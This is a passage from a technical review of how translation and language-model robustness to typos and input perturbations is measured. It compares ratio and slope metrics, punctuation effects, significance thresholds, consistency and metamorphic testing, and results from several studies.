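A value of 1 means that the score did not change. The performance drop rate in *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* is the same thing turned round, 1 − q′/q, with ROUGE-L as the metric. The relative score decrease that Michel and colleagues use is equal to the performance drop rate whenever the score falls, but they set it to zero whenever the score rises:

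relative score decrease = (q − q′) / q if q′ is below q, and 0 otherwise.

Their test for a successful attack adds this decrease to the source similarity and compares the sum with a threshold of 1. In one of their examples, a French sentence with three misspelled words had a source similarity of 0.81. The translation shrank to the two words "de plus", and the relative decrease was 0.84. The sum is 1.65, far above the threshold.

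The table shows the measures for Niu and colleagues' two hypothetical systems and for a third case in which the perturbed output scores higher.

| Measure | 40 → 38 | 37 → 37 | 40 → 42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| ROBUST | 0.95 | 1 | 1.05 |
| Performance drop rate | 5% | 0% | −5% |
| Relative score decrease | 5% | 0% | 0% |

The system whose score stays at 37 is more robust on every measure, but the other is still the better choice for noisy text. The ratio is mainly useful to developers who want to know whether a training method made a system less sensitive.

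Niu and colleagues got a similar result in a real experiment when they changed the letter case of English sentences and had two systems translate them into Japanese. A system trained with one fixed way of splitting words into pieces fell from 24.3 to 20.4 BLEU, a ROBUST of 0.84. A system trained with varied splits fell from 22.6 to 20.0, a ROBUST of 0.88. The first system's lead on the perturbed text is within the margin of error, so it is fair to conclude that the more robust system was no better at translating it.

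The argument for ratios is that they make results comparable across languages. With about one word in ten misspelled, the fixed-split system lost 10.3 BLEU from English to German and only 5.2 from English to Finnish. But its scores without the misspellings were 39.7 for German and 20.4 for Finnish, so ROBUST was 0.74 for both. Michel and colleagues use a relative measure for the same reason, because scores are higher for easier language pairs and can fall further.

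A ratio can mislead when the clean score is low. One BLEU point is 2.5% of a score of 40 but 10% of a score of 10, and random variation also becomes a larger share of the score. Niu and colleagues estimated a standard deviation of 0.7 points for a system that scored 39.7 on news, just under 2% of the score, and 0.6 points for one that scored 9.7 on Japanese comments from Reddit, or 6%. A relative loss of several per cent on the Reddit comments could therefore arise by chance.

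### A slope instead of a single loss

All these measures describe one amount of noise. Peters and Martins (2024), in *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, perturb between 10% and 100% of the words in a test set and summarise the whole curve in one number, which is how they found newer models to be much less sensitive to typos than older ones. If p is the share of perturbed words and Δ(p) is the COMET score at that level minus the clean score, they fit the straight line Δ(p) = b × p. The line has to pass through zero because no noise means no loss. By the usual least-squares method,

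COMET-slope = b = Σ p × Δ(p) / Σ p²,

where the sums run over the noise levels. A slope of −20 would mean that the system loses about 20 COMET points when every word contains an error. Values closer to zero are better.

The slope is easy to compare across systems, but it mostly reflects heavy noise. With ten equally spaced levels, the five from 60% upwards carry about 86% of the weight. If a system loses 0.4 points when a tenth of the words have typos and 40 points when all of them do, with the loss growing as the square of the noise, its slope is about −31. That implies a loss of about 3 points at the lowest level, nearly eight times the real one. For ordinary text with a few typos, the score at 10% noise is more informative than the slope.

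### Why a real error can cost nothing

The sentence about July 1969 from Michel and colleagues shows how the metric can miss an error. Two misspellings cause the translation to drop the month, but the recorded loss is zero.

With its standard settings, chrF scores a damaged translation slightly above a correct one when the reference is "This is from July, 1969." The damaged translation, "This is. in 1969.", scores about 35, and the correct one, "This was in July 1969.", scores about 34. The damaged translation begins just like the reference, while the correct one has "was" instead of "is" and so shares no long run of characters with the reference at the start. Matching "is" raises the damaged translation's score more than dropping "July" lowers it.

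Because the score went up, the relative score decrease is zero by definition. Allowing a negative value would have been no better, since the damage would then have counted as a small improvement. A reference that read "This was in July 1969" would have revealed the error.

### What the clipping at zero does to an average

Michel and colleagues clip the decrease in score at zero to keep every value between 0 and 1. This makes sense for a single attack, because an attack that improves the translation has failed. Over many sentences, though, clipping removes the gains and keeps the losses. If two translations change to equally good wordings, and by chance one score falls from 50 to 40 while the other rises from 40 to 50, only the fall counts.

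| How the two results are combined | Recorded loss |
|---|---|
| Average the scores, then compare (45 → 45) | 0% |
| Compare each sentence, then average (20% and −25%) | −2.5% |
| Compare each sentence, clip at zero, then average (20% and 0%) | 10% |

A system that only rewords its translations would therefore show a loss under the last method, and more rewording would produce a larger loss. Clipped averages need a baseline, such as the loss that run-to-run variation alone produces.

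*Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* reports absolute values of the performance drop rate, so a 5% gain looks the same as a 5% loss. For one summarisation model trained with the paper's method, the values are 0.0006 for typos, 0.0015 for synonyms and 0.0057 for paraphrases. Their average is 0.0026, but the paper gives 0.0012, which would be the average if the two smaller values were gains and the sign was dropped only after averaging. The paper uses 0.0012 to claim an 81% reduction compared with a rival method; with 0.0026 the reduction would be about 60%. All three changes are below 1% of the clean score, so a reader would be unlikely to notice them.

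How a metric combines sentences affects its scores, and so any loss computed from them. Papineni and colleagues pool the counts across sentences, which gives a long sentence more influence than a short one. Averaging sentence scores gives both the same influence, so a wrong two-word reply can lower the average as much as a ruined paragraph. Both choices are defensible, but their results are not interchangeable.

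### Which source text the metric receives

Unlike BLEU, chrF and ROUGE-L, COMET uses the source text, so a researcher has to choose whether to give it the clean version or the perturbed one that the system translated. Peters and Martins give it the clean version.

For typos, it is better to give COMET the clean source when scoring both outputs. Suppose a system translates "medicnie" exactly as it translates "medicine". The outputs are identical, so the loss should be zero. With the clean source both times, COMET's inputs are also identical and the loss is zero. With the misspelled source for one of them, the score could change because the typo affected COMET's own embeddings, and the change would be wrongly attributed to the translation system.

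If the perturbation changed the meaning, the clean source is the wrong choice, as is the old reference, because both keep the original meaning. Real social media posts also have no clean source unless somebody writes a corrected version.

### The cost of a full stop

Scores can also fall because of details that no reader would count as a loss. In the meeting example, adding a full stop as a separate token at the end of the clean output lowers BLEU from 100 to 86 when the reference is unpunctuated, because the precisions become 8/9, 7/8, 6/7 and 5/6. chrF falls only to 99.4.

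Jwalapuram (2023), in *Pulling Out All The Full Stops*, measured this effect systematically. The method takes sentences that have no final punctuation, adds one character to each, and scores the result with the original sentence as the reference. Everything else matches perfectly, so any loss comes from the added character. These are the losses in points for German and English sentences:

| Added at the end | BLEU | chrF | COMET |
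|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop, German | 9.7 | 0.3 | 7.5 |
| Question mark, German | 9.7 | 0.3 | 24.9 |
| Full stop, English | 9.1 | 0.4 | 6.8 |
| Question mark, English | 9.1 | 0.4 | 18.2 |

The COMET points are on an older scale, where a perfect match scored about 125, so the absolute numbers cannot be compared with scores from current versions. The larger penalty for a question mark is defensible, because a question mark can turn a statement into a question, but the penalty for a full stop is harder to defend.

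If a robustness test adds a full stop to the source text, a good system will add one to the translation, but the reference will still have none. Jwalapuram considered adding the full stop to the reference too, but found that this raised scores because every sentence then had one more matching character. The study instead removed or restored final punctuation in the translation of the perturbed input to match the translation of the clean input.

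Without such a correction, harmless punctuation can lower a score more than a mistranslation does. In one of Jwalapuram's examples, adding a full stop to "Deauthorize your e-book reader" lowered the score by 1.9 COMET points. In another, an exclamation mark in the German source changed the translation from "Elon Musk lets Tesla shares rise" to "Elon Musk makes Tesla shares rise", which lowered the score by only 0.8. The problem also affects ordinary test sets. In the Japanese-to-English set from a 2022 translation competition, up to 10% of the references ended with different punctuation from their source sentences, so a system could lose points for copying the source's punctuation.

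A changed translation can score higher on chrF and still be wrong. When Jwalapuram added a question mark to a German sentence about having to pay for shipping again, one system's translation changed from a statement to the question "And do I have to pay shipping costs again?" Jwalapuram judged this wrong because the German word order calls for "And I have to pay shipping again?" The translation's chrF still rose from 17.5 to 23.4, probably because it now included "costs", a word in the reference.

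### How large does a difference have to be?

Researchers commonly run a significance test, which estimates how easily chance in the choice of sentences could have produced the difference. This helps rule out flukes, but it does not show that anyone would notice the difference. Adding a full stop to every sentence lowers every score, so the result will always be significant, as Jwalapuram points out. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Metrics Maze*, also found that scoring the same two systems on more sentences made the difference between them more significant, even though its average size stayed roughly the same.

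*When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard* (Nishimwe, Sagot and Bawden, 2025) uses the rule of thumb that a difference in scores is meaningful only if it is larger than 0.5 COMET points or 2 BLEU points. These thresholds come from Kocmi and colleagues, who used human judgements on 6,530 pairs of translation systems to estimate, for each size of difference, how often people agreed with the metric about which system was better.

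| Agreement with people | BLEU | chrF | COMET-20 | COMET-22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (a coin toss) | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| 60% | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.18 |
| 75% | 1.79 | 1.28 | 1.67 | 0.45 |
| 80% | 2.34 | 1.63 | 2.10 | 0.56 |
| 90% | never | 3.05 | 3.45 | 0.94 |

Under the rule of thumb, people would therefore agree with the metric in only 75% to 80% of comparisons. The rule applies only to COMET-22, the version from 2022. With the 2020 version, agreement is below 60% for a difference of 0.5 points. Readers can't tell whether "a loss of one COMET point" matters unless the paper names the version.

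Kocmi and colleagues claim that a difference of 0.56 COMET-22 points is about as reliable as one of 2.34 BLEU points, not that it will bring 80% agreement with human judgement everywhere. Agreement depends heavily on how closely related the two systems are. A gain of 2 BLEU matched human judgement about 90% of the time when one system was an improved version of the other, but only about 55% of the time, close to chance, when different teams had built them. COMET-style metrics were much more reliable than BLEU for unrelated systems, and Kocmi and colleagues advise against ever using BLEU or chrF to compare such systems.

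The thresholds are a reasonable guide for robustness tests, but they are not calibrated for them. Kocmi and colleagues compared two systems on the same clean input, whereas a robustness test compares one system with itself on clean and perturbed input. A perturbation can change a system's style or make it break down in ways that an ordinary upgrade does not. The thresholds also apply only to averages over a test set. A change of 2 BLEU in a single sentence means almost nothing, since a full stop can account for 14 points.

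It is safer to convert a ratio of BLEU scores back into points before interpreting it. A ratio equates a one-point loss from 20 BLEU with a three-point loss from 60, but Kocmi and colleagues did not have the data to find out whether one point means as much to people at 20 as at 60. A ROBUST of 0.95 is a loss of 2 BLEU for a system that starts at 40, which just meets the rule of thumb. For a system that starts at 10, it is a loss of half a point, and people agree with BLEU on differences of that size only about 55% of the time.

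## What can be learned by comparing two outputs without a reference?

References are expensive, and scoring against only one can make a correct output look wrong. Researchers can avoid both problems by comparing the clean output y directly with the perturbed output y′. This lets them test any text they can perturb, but they lose their only independent evidence of what a correct output looks like.

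### Scoring the similarity of two outputs

Niu and colleagues measure consistency with BLEU. BLEU can give a different result when the two texts swap roles, so they compute it both ways and take the harmonic mean:

CONSIS = 2 × BLEU(y′, y) × BLEU(y, y′) / [BLEU(y′, y) + BLEU(y, y′)].

The scores below are for three pairs of texts based on the medicine leaflet, in lower case and without punctuation. The second text in each bracket serves as the reference.

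| Clean output y | Perturbed output y′ | BLEU(y′, y) | BLEU(y, y′) | CONSIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| do not take the tablets on an empty stomach | do take the tablets on an empty stomach | 77 | 75 | 76 |
| do not take the tablets on an empty stomach | never take the tablets on an empty stomach | 74 | 73 | 73 |
| the tablets have no stomach | the tablets have no stomach | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Niu and colleagues claim that consistency is sufficient for robustness. That claim therefore holds only at a score of exactly 100, and even the nonsense in the last row scores 100. Below 100, the dangerous advice in the first row scores higher than the correct advice in the second.

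To support using consistency in practice, Niu and colleagues trained three versions of a small model for each of eight translation directions. The versions differed only in how they split words into pieces. The researchers then misspelled 5% to 20% of the words or changed the letter case in 30% to 90% of the sentences. Within each language pair, CONSIS correlated with ROBUST (the ratio q′/q) at 0.91 to 0.98. Niu and colleagues concluded that, for this class of models, low consistency indicates a drop in quality and CONSIS can replace ROBUST when there is no reference.

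Some of that correlation comes from testing at different noise levels. Heavier noise changes more words and ruins more sentences, so both scores fall. The model rankings at a fixed noise level are better evidence, and there the two scores nearly always put the three models in the same order.

Even so, consistency scores are of little use for comparing models across different language pairs and types of input change. With changes of letter case, the basic English-to-German model had a CONSIS of 73 and a ROBUST of 0.80. With misspellings, the basic English-to-Japanese model had a much lower CONSIS, 55, but a slightly higher ROBUST, 0.82.

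The correlation also may not hold for large language models. Niu and colleagues' models were trained to translate from a fixed collection of sentence pairs, and when a typo changed their output, it was often because they had lost a word. A large language model may have several good wordings available with almost equal probability. A typo can then change which one it chooses even though it interprets the sentence just as well, which lowers consistency without lowering quality.

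### Steadier translations that are no better

The link between consistency and quality weakened even among small translation models. *Pseudo-Label Training and Model Inertia in Neural Machine Translation* (Hsu, Currey and colleagues, 2023) studied a training method in which one model translates a large set of sentences and a second model learns from a mix of those translations and human ones. Machine translations are more uniform than human translations, so the second model's training data contains fewer ways of saying the same thing.

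The table compares this method with ordinary training and with varied word splits, which did well in Niu and colleagues' tests. The figures are averages for translation from English into German, Russian and Japanese, with about one word in ten misspelled. The loss is the fall in BLEURT, another learned metric, on the paper's scale.

| Training method | CONSIS | Quality loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 65.8 | 0.81 |
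| Varied word splits | 71.9 | 0.55 |
| Machine translations added | 70.4 | 0.87 |

Both methods raised consistency by about five or six points. Varied splits also cut the loss by a third, while adding machine translations increased it slightly. Niu also co-authored this paper, which states that the more stable translations are not necessarily better.

Bremerman and colleagues needed a score for many inputs at once, because each of their Duolingo sentences had hundreds of equivalent wordings. Their measure, CONSIST, sorts the translations into groups of identical ones and ranks the groups by size. If there are n inputs and the groups have g₁, g₂, g₃ and so on members, starting with the largest, then

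CONSIST = (1/n) × (g₁/1 + g₂/2 + g₃/3 + …).

In their example, 1,000 wordings of a sentence produce three translations, which occur 750, 200 and 50 times. The score is (750 + 100 + 16.7)/1,000, or about 0.87. It would be 1 if every wording had the same translation, and below 0.01 if every translation were different.

CONSIST is very strict. It puts a translation with an extra comma into a new group, just as it does one that begins "For obsession" instead of "Please". Bremerman and colleagues defend this for cases where another program processes the translation, since small variations can cause large errors in later steps, but they concede that the measure may not work well for long outputs. They also tried averaging BLEU over every pair of translations, which allows for partial similarity. This ranked four Portuguese-to-English systems in the same order as CONSIST, but it requires many comparisons,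 since 1,000 translations make 499,500 pairs.

They report quality separately from consistency, and their results for the translation model M2M-100 show why that is necessary. CONSIST scores are multiplied by 100 here.

| Source language | Further training | BLEU | CONSIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | Ten random wordings per sentence | 65.2 | 73.8 |
| Japanese | All available wordings | 55.3 | 75.2 |
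| Portuguese | None | 49.5 | 54.7 |
| Portuguese | Most common wording only | 51.2 | 47.3 |

Training on all the Japanese wordings gave slightly steadier translations than training on ten, but BLEU was ten points lower. In Portuguese, training on the most common wording raised BLEU a little but made the translations much less steady. BLEU used a single reference, so some of these differences may come from wording, though wording alone seems unlikely to explain a ten-point gap.

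### Cleaned tweets

Researchers rarely have informal text with both a cleaned version and a reference translation. Peters and Martins knew of no such collection, so alongside their tests with artificial typos they used MultiLexNorm, which pairs social media posts, mostly tweets, with manually cleaned versions but has no translations. They took 1,967 English, 583 German and 531 Spanish posts, in which between 7% and 9% of the words were non-standard.

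Each model translated the cleaned post x into y and the original post x′ into y′. Peters and Martins then computed three scores:

- **faux-BLEU** = BLEU(y′, y), with the clean output in place of a reference
- **faux-COMET** = the COMET score of y′, again with y in place of a reference
- **ΔQE** = QE(x, y) − QE(x, y′)

QE stands for quality estimation. They used COMETKiwi, a relative of COMET that predicts a human rating from the source text and the translation alone. They gave it the clean source both times, as they did with COMET in their typo tests. A positive ΔQE means the translation of the original post was worse.

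The most interesting comparison is between NLLB, a translation model that covers about 200 languages, and Tower, a language model tuned for translation. Newer models outperform both.

| Direction | faux-BLEU, NLLB | faux-BLEU, Tower | ΔQE, NLLB | ΔQE, Tower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 86.1 | 87.3 | 2.73 | 1.74 |
| German to English | 75.8 | 74.6 | 2.70 | 2.18 |
| English to Spanish | 88.2 | 87.9 | 2.16 | 1.50 |
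| Spanish to English | 88.0 | 85.5 | 2.39 | 1.98 |

NLLB kept more of its wording in three of the four directions, but Tower lost less quality in all four. Tower did better on faux-COMET in three directions, and NLLB was barely ahead from Spanish to English.

The disagreement is sharper for OPUS, a set of much smaller models that each handle one language pair. From German to English, OPUS scored higher than Tower on faux-BLEU (75.4 to 74.6), but its ΔQE was 4.04, nearly twice Tower's. Anyone choosing between them by faux-BLEU would have picked the model that the slang harmed more.

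faux-BLEU rewards a model for repeating the words of y, its translation of the clean input, including any mistakes. faux-COMET allows for synonyms but still treats y as correct, so a y′ that fixes an error in y can lose points. ΔQE measures the change in estimated quality regardless of wording, so a model that translates both versions equally badly gets a perfect score of zero.

Peters and Martins suggest that NLLB preserves the choice of words, while Tower preserves "deeper" features. The most natural reading is that Tower reworded more, mostly without harm, but this depends on COMETKiwi's estimates, which nobody checked against human ratings of these posts. Some of the gaps in faux-BLEU are also tiny. And because ΔQE is an average, many slight improvements can hide a few ruined translations.

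### Testing relations between outputs

Metamorphic testing judges each pair of outputs instead of scoring a whole model. If the outputs break the rule for how they should be related, the software reports a violation. This suggests that at least one output is wrong but does not show which. The tests differ mainly in how they compare the outputs, and most of their false alarms and missed errors come from this comparison.

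**Structure invariance.** He and Meister hide one noun or adjective in a sentence and have the language model BERT suggest other words that fit the gap. They translate all the versions, then run a parser that labels the grammatical relations between words in each translation, such as subject and object. The distance between two translations is the sum of the absolute differences in how often each relation occurs. For example, if two translations differ only in that one has two objects and three modifiers and the other has one object and four modifiers, the distance is 2. The software reports the pair if the distance is above a chosen threshold.

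In one example, Google Translate correctly translated "I live on campus with smart people" into Chinese. When "tall" replaced "smart", the translation meant "I live on campus, I am tall." The two translations differed in structure, which revealed the error.

On 200 sentences from CNN, the method made 92 reports about Google Translate and 100 about Bing, and about 70% of them involved a real error. Comparing the translations letter by letter was less accurate, at 55% and 59%, partly because a translator can legitimately move a phrase like "on Friday" to another place. But the standard behind the 70% figure was lenient, because He and Meister counted a report as correct if either translation contained an error, even one unrelated to the changed word.

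**Pathological invariance.** Gupta initially reported 331 cases of identical translation, of which only 45.3% were real errors. The rest were false alarms, such as the snail and the slug. The fuller version of the work reports 308 wrong translations from Google and 223 from Bing.

The test also misses every error outside the changed word. In one pair from *Word Closure-Based Metamorphic Testing for Machine Translation*, "pandemic" was replaced with "holiday" in a sentence about what "most policies" would pay for. Bing translated "policies" as insurance policies in one version and as government policies in the other. The two translations differed, so the test passed them. In the same study, the test flagged no errors for 274 English sentence pairs translated by three commercial systems, although annotators found 138 violations of the broader rule that unchanged words should keep their meaning.

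**Word closure** checks that broader rule directly. Software first links each word in the two inputs to its translation. It then gathers the linked words into the smallest groups that have no links to anything outside, called closures. In the example above, one closure contains "policies" from each input and the Chinese word for it from each output. The software compares the meanings of the two Chinese words and reports a violation if they differ too much. Finally, it tries to match any leftover words to detect a word that one translation has and the other lacks.

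The study compared word closure with structure invariance on 175 English-to-Chinese pairs from Google Translate, 33 of which contained a real violation.

| Method | Correct reports | False alarms | Missed violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure invariance | 16 | 25 | 17 |
| Word closure | 28 | 17 | 5 |

Structure invariance did much worse here than in He and Meister's own test, but the annotators here were looking for broken relations between the translations rather than for any error, and Google Translate had changed by 2023. In one case that structure invariance missed, Google translated "taking down listing" as "removed from shelves" in one version and "delete list" in the other. The grammatical distance between the two translations was only 2, below the threshold.

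On one set of Chinese-to-English pairs, word closure found 48 of 79 violations, while an older method called CAT found 65 but raised 103 false alarms to word closure's 30. Across all the English-to-Chinese tests, between 30% and 44% of word closure's reports were false. Comparing two outputs without a reference cannot catch a word that the system mistranslates the same way both times.

### False alarms with language models

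In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) applied the approach to GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2, all since superseded. They collected 191 rules from 44 earlier papers and used 36 of them in about 561,000 tests. The tasks did not include translation; they were answering questions about a passage, judging whether one sentence follows from another, rating sentiment, and naming the relation between two people or things.

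On average, 18% of the tests ended in a violation, from 14% for GPT-4 to 21% for Hermes 2. The researchers checked 967 violations by hand and judged 62% to be real faults and 38% false alarms. They drew the same number from each combination of model, task and rule, which gave a rule that rarely failed as much weight as one that failed often, so the share of false alarms among all violations could be higher or lower. Reported false-alarm rates for earlier metamorphic tests of translation systems ranged from 0% to 57%.

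The most common cause of false alarms was a perturbation that did not work as intended. Under one rule, a misspelled question should get the same answer, but the software turned "capital" into "apitpul", which few readers would recognise. Other false alarms came from comparing the outputs. Cho and colleagues used a neural model to score how similar two answers were, and it often failed to match "unknown" with another phrase that meant the same thing. This accounted for 31% of the false alarms in question answering. In the relation task, the model might give two different but correct answers, describing Charles II first as the "son" of Charles I and then as his "successor".

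False alarms like these should be at least as common in translation and summarisation, where outputs are longer and can be worded acceptably in more ways. Output comparison produced no false alarms in the task where the model had to choose between three fixed labels.

The test questions came with known answers, so Cho and colleagues could also count the opposite problem, in which a model satisfies the rule but answers incorrectly. GPT-4 satisfied the rule in about 85% of its tests, but in about a quarter of those its answer to the original input did not match the known answer. Some of these answers were probably acceptable alternatives, but in many of the other cases the model must have been wrong both before and after the perturbation.

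### How much would the output have changed anyway?

A language model usually picks each token partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different texts. Setting the temperature, which controls the randomness, to zero reduces this variation but doesn't always remove it. If a researcher runs the clean input once and the perturbed input once, any difference between the outputs could come from the perturbation, run-to-run variation, or both.

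Cho and colleagues measured how much this matters for their violations by rerunning each of 99,099 failed tests nine times with identical inputs.

| Failures in ten runs | Share of tests |
|---|---|
| 1 (only the original run) | 8% |
| 2 to 5 | about 31% |
| 6 to 9 | about 34% |
| 10 | 28% |

They conclude that inconsistency between runs is not a major concern, since 62% of the violations recurred in most runs. That seems too optimistic for anyone who runs each test only once. The other 38% occurred in half the runs or fewer, and a single run can't show which violations those are. The experiment also leaves out the tests that passed the first time, some of which would presumably have failed on another run.

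Repeating a test does not show whether a violation is a real fault. Among the violations that people checked, 21% of the real faults recurred in all ten runs, as did 23% of the false alarms. Of the violations caused by a faulty perturbation, 46% recurred in all ten. This makes sense, because an input whose meaning has changed will keep producing a different answer.

Hsu and colleagues show that a similarity score can be misleading without a baseline. They trained the same English-to-German system twice, changing only the random starting values. The two systems' translations had a similarity of 72.5 on the same BLEU-based scale as CONSIS. Misspelling about one word in ten gave almost the same score, 73.1. The misspellings made the translations worse, whereas there is no reason to expect one set of random starting values to be better than another.

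Only 14% of the translations were identical after retraining. Two professional annotators agreed that the new translation was worse in 18% of cases, averaged over both orders of comparison. So they agreed that one version was worse in roughly 36% of cases, and in about half, the wording changed but they did not agree that either version was worse.

A researcher can separate the effect of a perturbation from run-to-run variation by running the clean input twice. The similarity between the two clean outputs is the baseline for that sentence. In this invented example, a model translates five sentences, and each score is the CONSIS between two outputs.

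| Sentence | Clean and clean again | Clean and perturbed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 88 | 2 |
| B | 60 | 57 | 3 |
| C | 100 | 98 | 2 |
| D | 75 | 77 | −2 |
| E | 75 | 40 | 35 |
| Average | 80 | 72 | 8 |

The score of 72 is 28 points below a perfect 100, but 20 of those points are lost between the two clean runs, with no perturbation. Without the second clean run, the perturbation would seem to account for all 28. Nearly all of the other 8 points come from sentence E. Comparing each sentence with its own baseline also shows that the perturbation has little effect on sentence B, which scores only 57 but whose translation varies almost as much when the input is unchanged.

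Five sentences are far too few to support a conclusion. The standard error of the average difference, which measures how much that average would vary from sample to sample, is about 7 points, almost as large as the difference itself. A real test needs many more sentences and preferably several runs of each version, since a single repeat can be unusually similar or different by chance.

Measures of quality need the same care, but their baseline is simpler. If two outputs come from the same input, there is no reason to expect either to be better, so the average ΔQE over many sentences should be close to zero, provided that gains are allowed to cancel losses. The researcher then mainly needs to know how far the average could stray from zero by chance.

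Turning off the randomness makes the baseline 100, but a reworded output still isn't necessarily worse. Peters and Martins removed randomness as far as they could by running GPT-3.5 at temperature zero and using beam search, a fixed procedure for finding a highly probable output, for the other models. Even then, a typo can cause a model to choose "probable" instead of "likely", and the new translation may be just as good.

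## How much do errors in the source text harm translation by language models?

Typing errors do much less damage to translations by language models than to translations by earlier systems. The fullest evidence comes from Peters and Martins, who used FLORES-200, a public set of sentences with human translations into about 200 languages. They translated between English and four other languages (German, French, Korean and Portuguese), in both directions, and put errors into between 10% and 100% of the words in the source text. They tested four kinds of error separately:

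- **Swap:** two neighbouring letters change places.
- **Drop:** one letter is missing.
- **Double:** one letter appears twice.
- **Wrong key:** a letter from a neighbouring key replaces the right one.

The OPUS models tested have between 74 and 235 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. NLLB has 3.3 billion and Tower has 7 billion. The size of GPT-3.5 is not public. The table gives the clean scores and the COMET-slopes (roughly, the points lost if every word contained an error) for English-to-German translation.

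| Model | Clean COMET | Swap | Drop | Double | Wrong key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS | 84.61 | −73.61 | −69.40 | −56.35 | −74.13 |
| NLLB | 87.82 | −22.45 | −22.13 | −3.73 | −26.20 |
| Tower | 88.21 | −19.42 | −18.42 | −3.21 | −28.64 |
| GPT-3.5 | 88.52 | −3.89 | −6.59 | −1.14 | −8.19 |

Comparing OPUS and GPT-3.5 only on clean text would not reveal how differently they handle swapped letters. They score less than four points apart on clean text, but OPUS loses about 19 times as much as GPT-3.5 when letters are swapped. The contrast is starker from French to English, where OPUS is only 0.24 points behind on clean text but has a swap slope of −66.00, compared with −5.85 for GPT-3.5.

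Most real text has far fewer errors than the text in these tests. If the fitted lines held when a tenth of the words had swapped letters, OPUS would lose about 7 points on English-to-German translation, NLLB and Tower about 2, and GPT-3.5 about 0.4. GPT-3.5's loss would be below the half-point that researchers often treat as the smallest meaningful difference. These estimates are rough because the slopes mostly reflect heavy noise.

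Peters and Martins also measured how fluent the translations were by the probability that GPT-2, an older language model, assigned to them. NLLB and GPT-3.5 kept producing fluent English as the French source text got worse. This is unsurprising for GPT-3.5, since its translations lost little quality. But NLLB's translations lost a good deal, so many of its mistakes were probably in well-formed sentences, where a reader who doesn't know French would have trouble spotting them.

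### Why are the newer models less sensitive?

Size and training on many languages don't fully explain why OPUS models declined more than the others, although they are the smallest in the test and the only ones limited to a single language pair. Peters and Martins ran the English-to-French swap test on three more models. Two of them, M2M-1.2B and NLLB-1.3B, are multilingual translation models of almost the same size. NLLB-1.3B declined about as little as the larger NLLB, but M2M-1.2B declined nearly as much as OPUS. A version of NLLB with only 600 million parameters fell between M2M-1.2B and NLLB-1.3B.

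So size and multilingual training are not enough to explain why some models are more robust. Special training doesn't explain it either, because the developers of the open models used no technique designed to make them robust. Training data is a plausible explanation, since a model trained on enough web text has processed many real misspellings. But Peters and Martins did not compare training data, and they leave the question open.

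They did look at tokenisers, which split text into tokens before a model processes it. A common word is often a single token, but a misspelling of it usually isn't in the tokeniser's vocabulary, so the tokeniser breaks it into several pieces and the model receives a quite different sequence. The average number of tokens per word measures this splitting. When every English word had a wrong-key error, this average rose from 1.25 to 2.71 for OPUS, from 1.40 to 2.20 for NLLB and from 1.24 to 2.23 for GPT-3.5.

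The OPUS tokeniser is therefore somewhat more fragile, but that can't explain much of the gap. NLLB's tokeniser broke up the misspelled words slightly less than GPT-3.5's did, yet these errors reduced the quality of NLLB's English-to-French translations about three times as much as they did GPT-3.5's.

Korean is a harder test for the tokeniser explanation. Tower splits even clean Korean into about six small pieces per word, and GPT-3.5 into about four, so a typo should disturb fewer of them. Peters and Martins confirmed this by measuring how closely the tokens of the clean and perturbed text matched, on a scale from 0 to 100.

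| Model | Token match after swaps, Korean | Swap slope, Korean to English | Swap slope, German to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS | 21.6 | −50.02 | −65.80 |
| NLLB | 27.6 | −22.89 | −18.20 |
| Tower | 50.0 | −26.16 | −28.54 |
| GPT-3.5 | 39.5 | −20.89 | −4.36 |

Tower handled Korean typos slightly worse than NLLB, though it would have done best if matching tokens were what counted. With Korean typos, GPT-3.5 also lost almost all of the lead it had in German.

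One possible reason is the Korean script, which combines letters into syllable blocks. Peters and Martins took the blocks apart and applied the errors to single keystrokes. In 한국 ("Korea"), swapping the two middle consonants gives 학눅, which changes both blocks. A swap may therefore do more damage in Korean than in German. The models may also be weaker in Korean. In *Why do Large Language Models Fail in Low-resource Translation?*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) tested 15 models on clean text and found that translation was generally worse for languages that used only a small share of a model's vocabulary. They did not add typos, so their result supports this explanation only indirectly.

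### Do the results hold for newer models?

Peters and Martins published the final version of their paper in July 2025, but they tested a version of GPT-3.5 from 2023. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 newer open models from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and OLMo 2 families, with between 1 and 13 billion parameters. The five tasks included translating FLORES sentences, and the researchers put typos in the source text but not in the instruction.

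The program MulTypo imitates the typos people make. It puts typos in long words more often than in short ones, never changes a word's first letter, and swaps two letters only if a typist would use different hands for them. It leaves numbers unchanged so that a typo cannot alter a quantity. Readers of English judged about 10 of 15 sentences with these typos natural, compared with about 5 of 15 sentences with errors generated without regard to keyboard layout.

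For Gemma 3 4B, Zhao and colleagues compared both kinds of artificial error with real ones from Wikipedia. These are its translation scores, where higher is better:

| Typo rate | Random errors | MulTypo | Wikipedia errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35.47 | 35.35 | 35.20 |
| 40% | 30.16 | 31.39 | 28.12 |
| 70% | 24.21 | 29.68 | 22.47 |

At an error rate of 10%, it hardly matters whether the errors come from MulTypo or Wikipedia. As the rate rises from 10% to 70%, the score falls by 16% with the MulTypo errors and by 36% with the Wikipedia errors. So a small model from 2025 can still lose a lot of quality, but only on text with far more errors than people normally make.

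Aliakbarzadeh, Flek and Karimi (2025) collected the Wikipedia errors for *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data*. They compared successive versions of Wikipedia pages and extracted pairs of words that differed by one letter, including 9,370 for English and 15,000 for German. This method finds real mistakes, but not only misspellings. One German example replaces "hören" ("hear") with "hörten" ("heard"), which is also a word. Zhao and colleagues note that the collection includes replacements with a different meaning. Part of the larger loss may therefore come from models correctly translating a word the editor had not meant to write.

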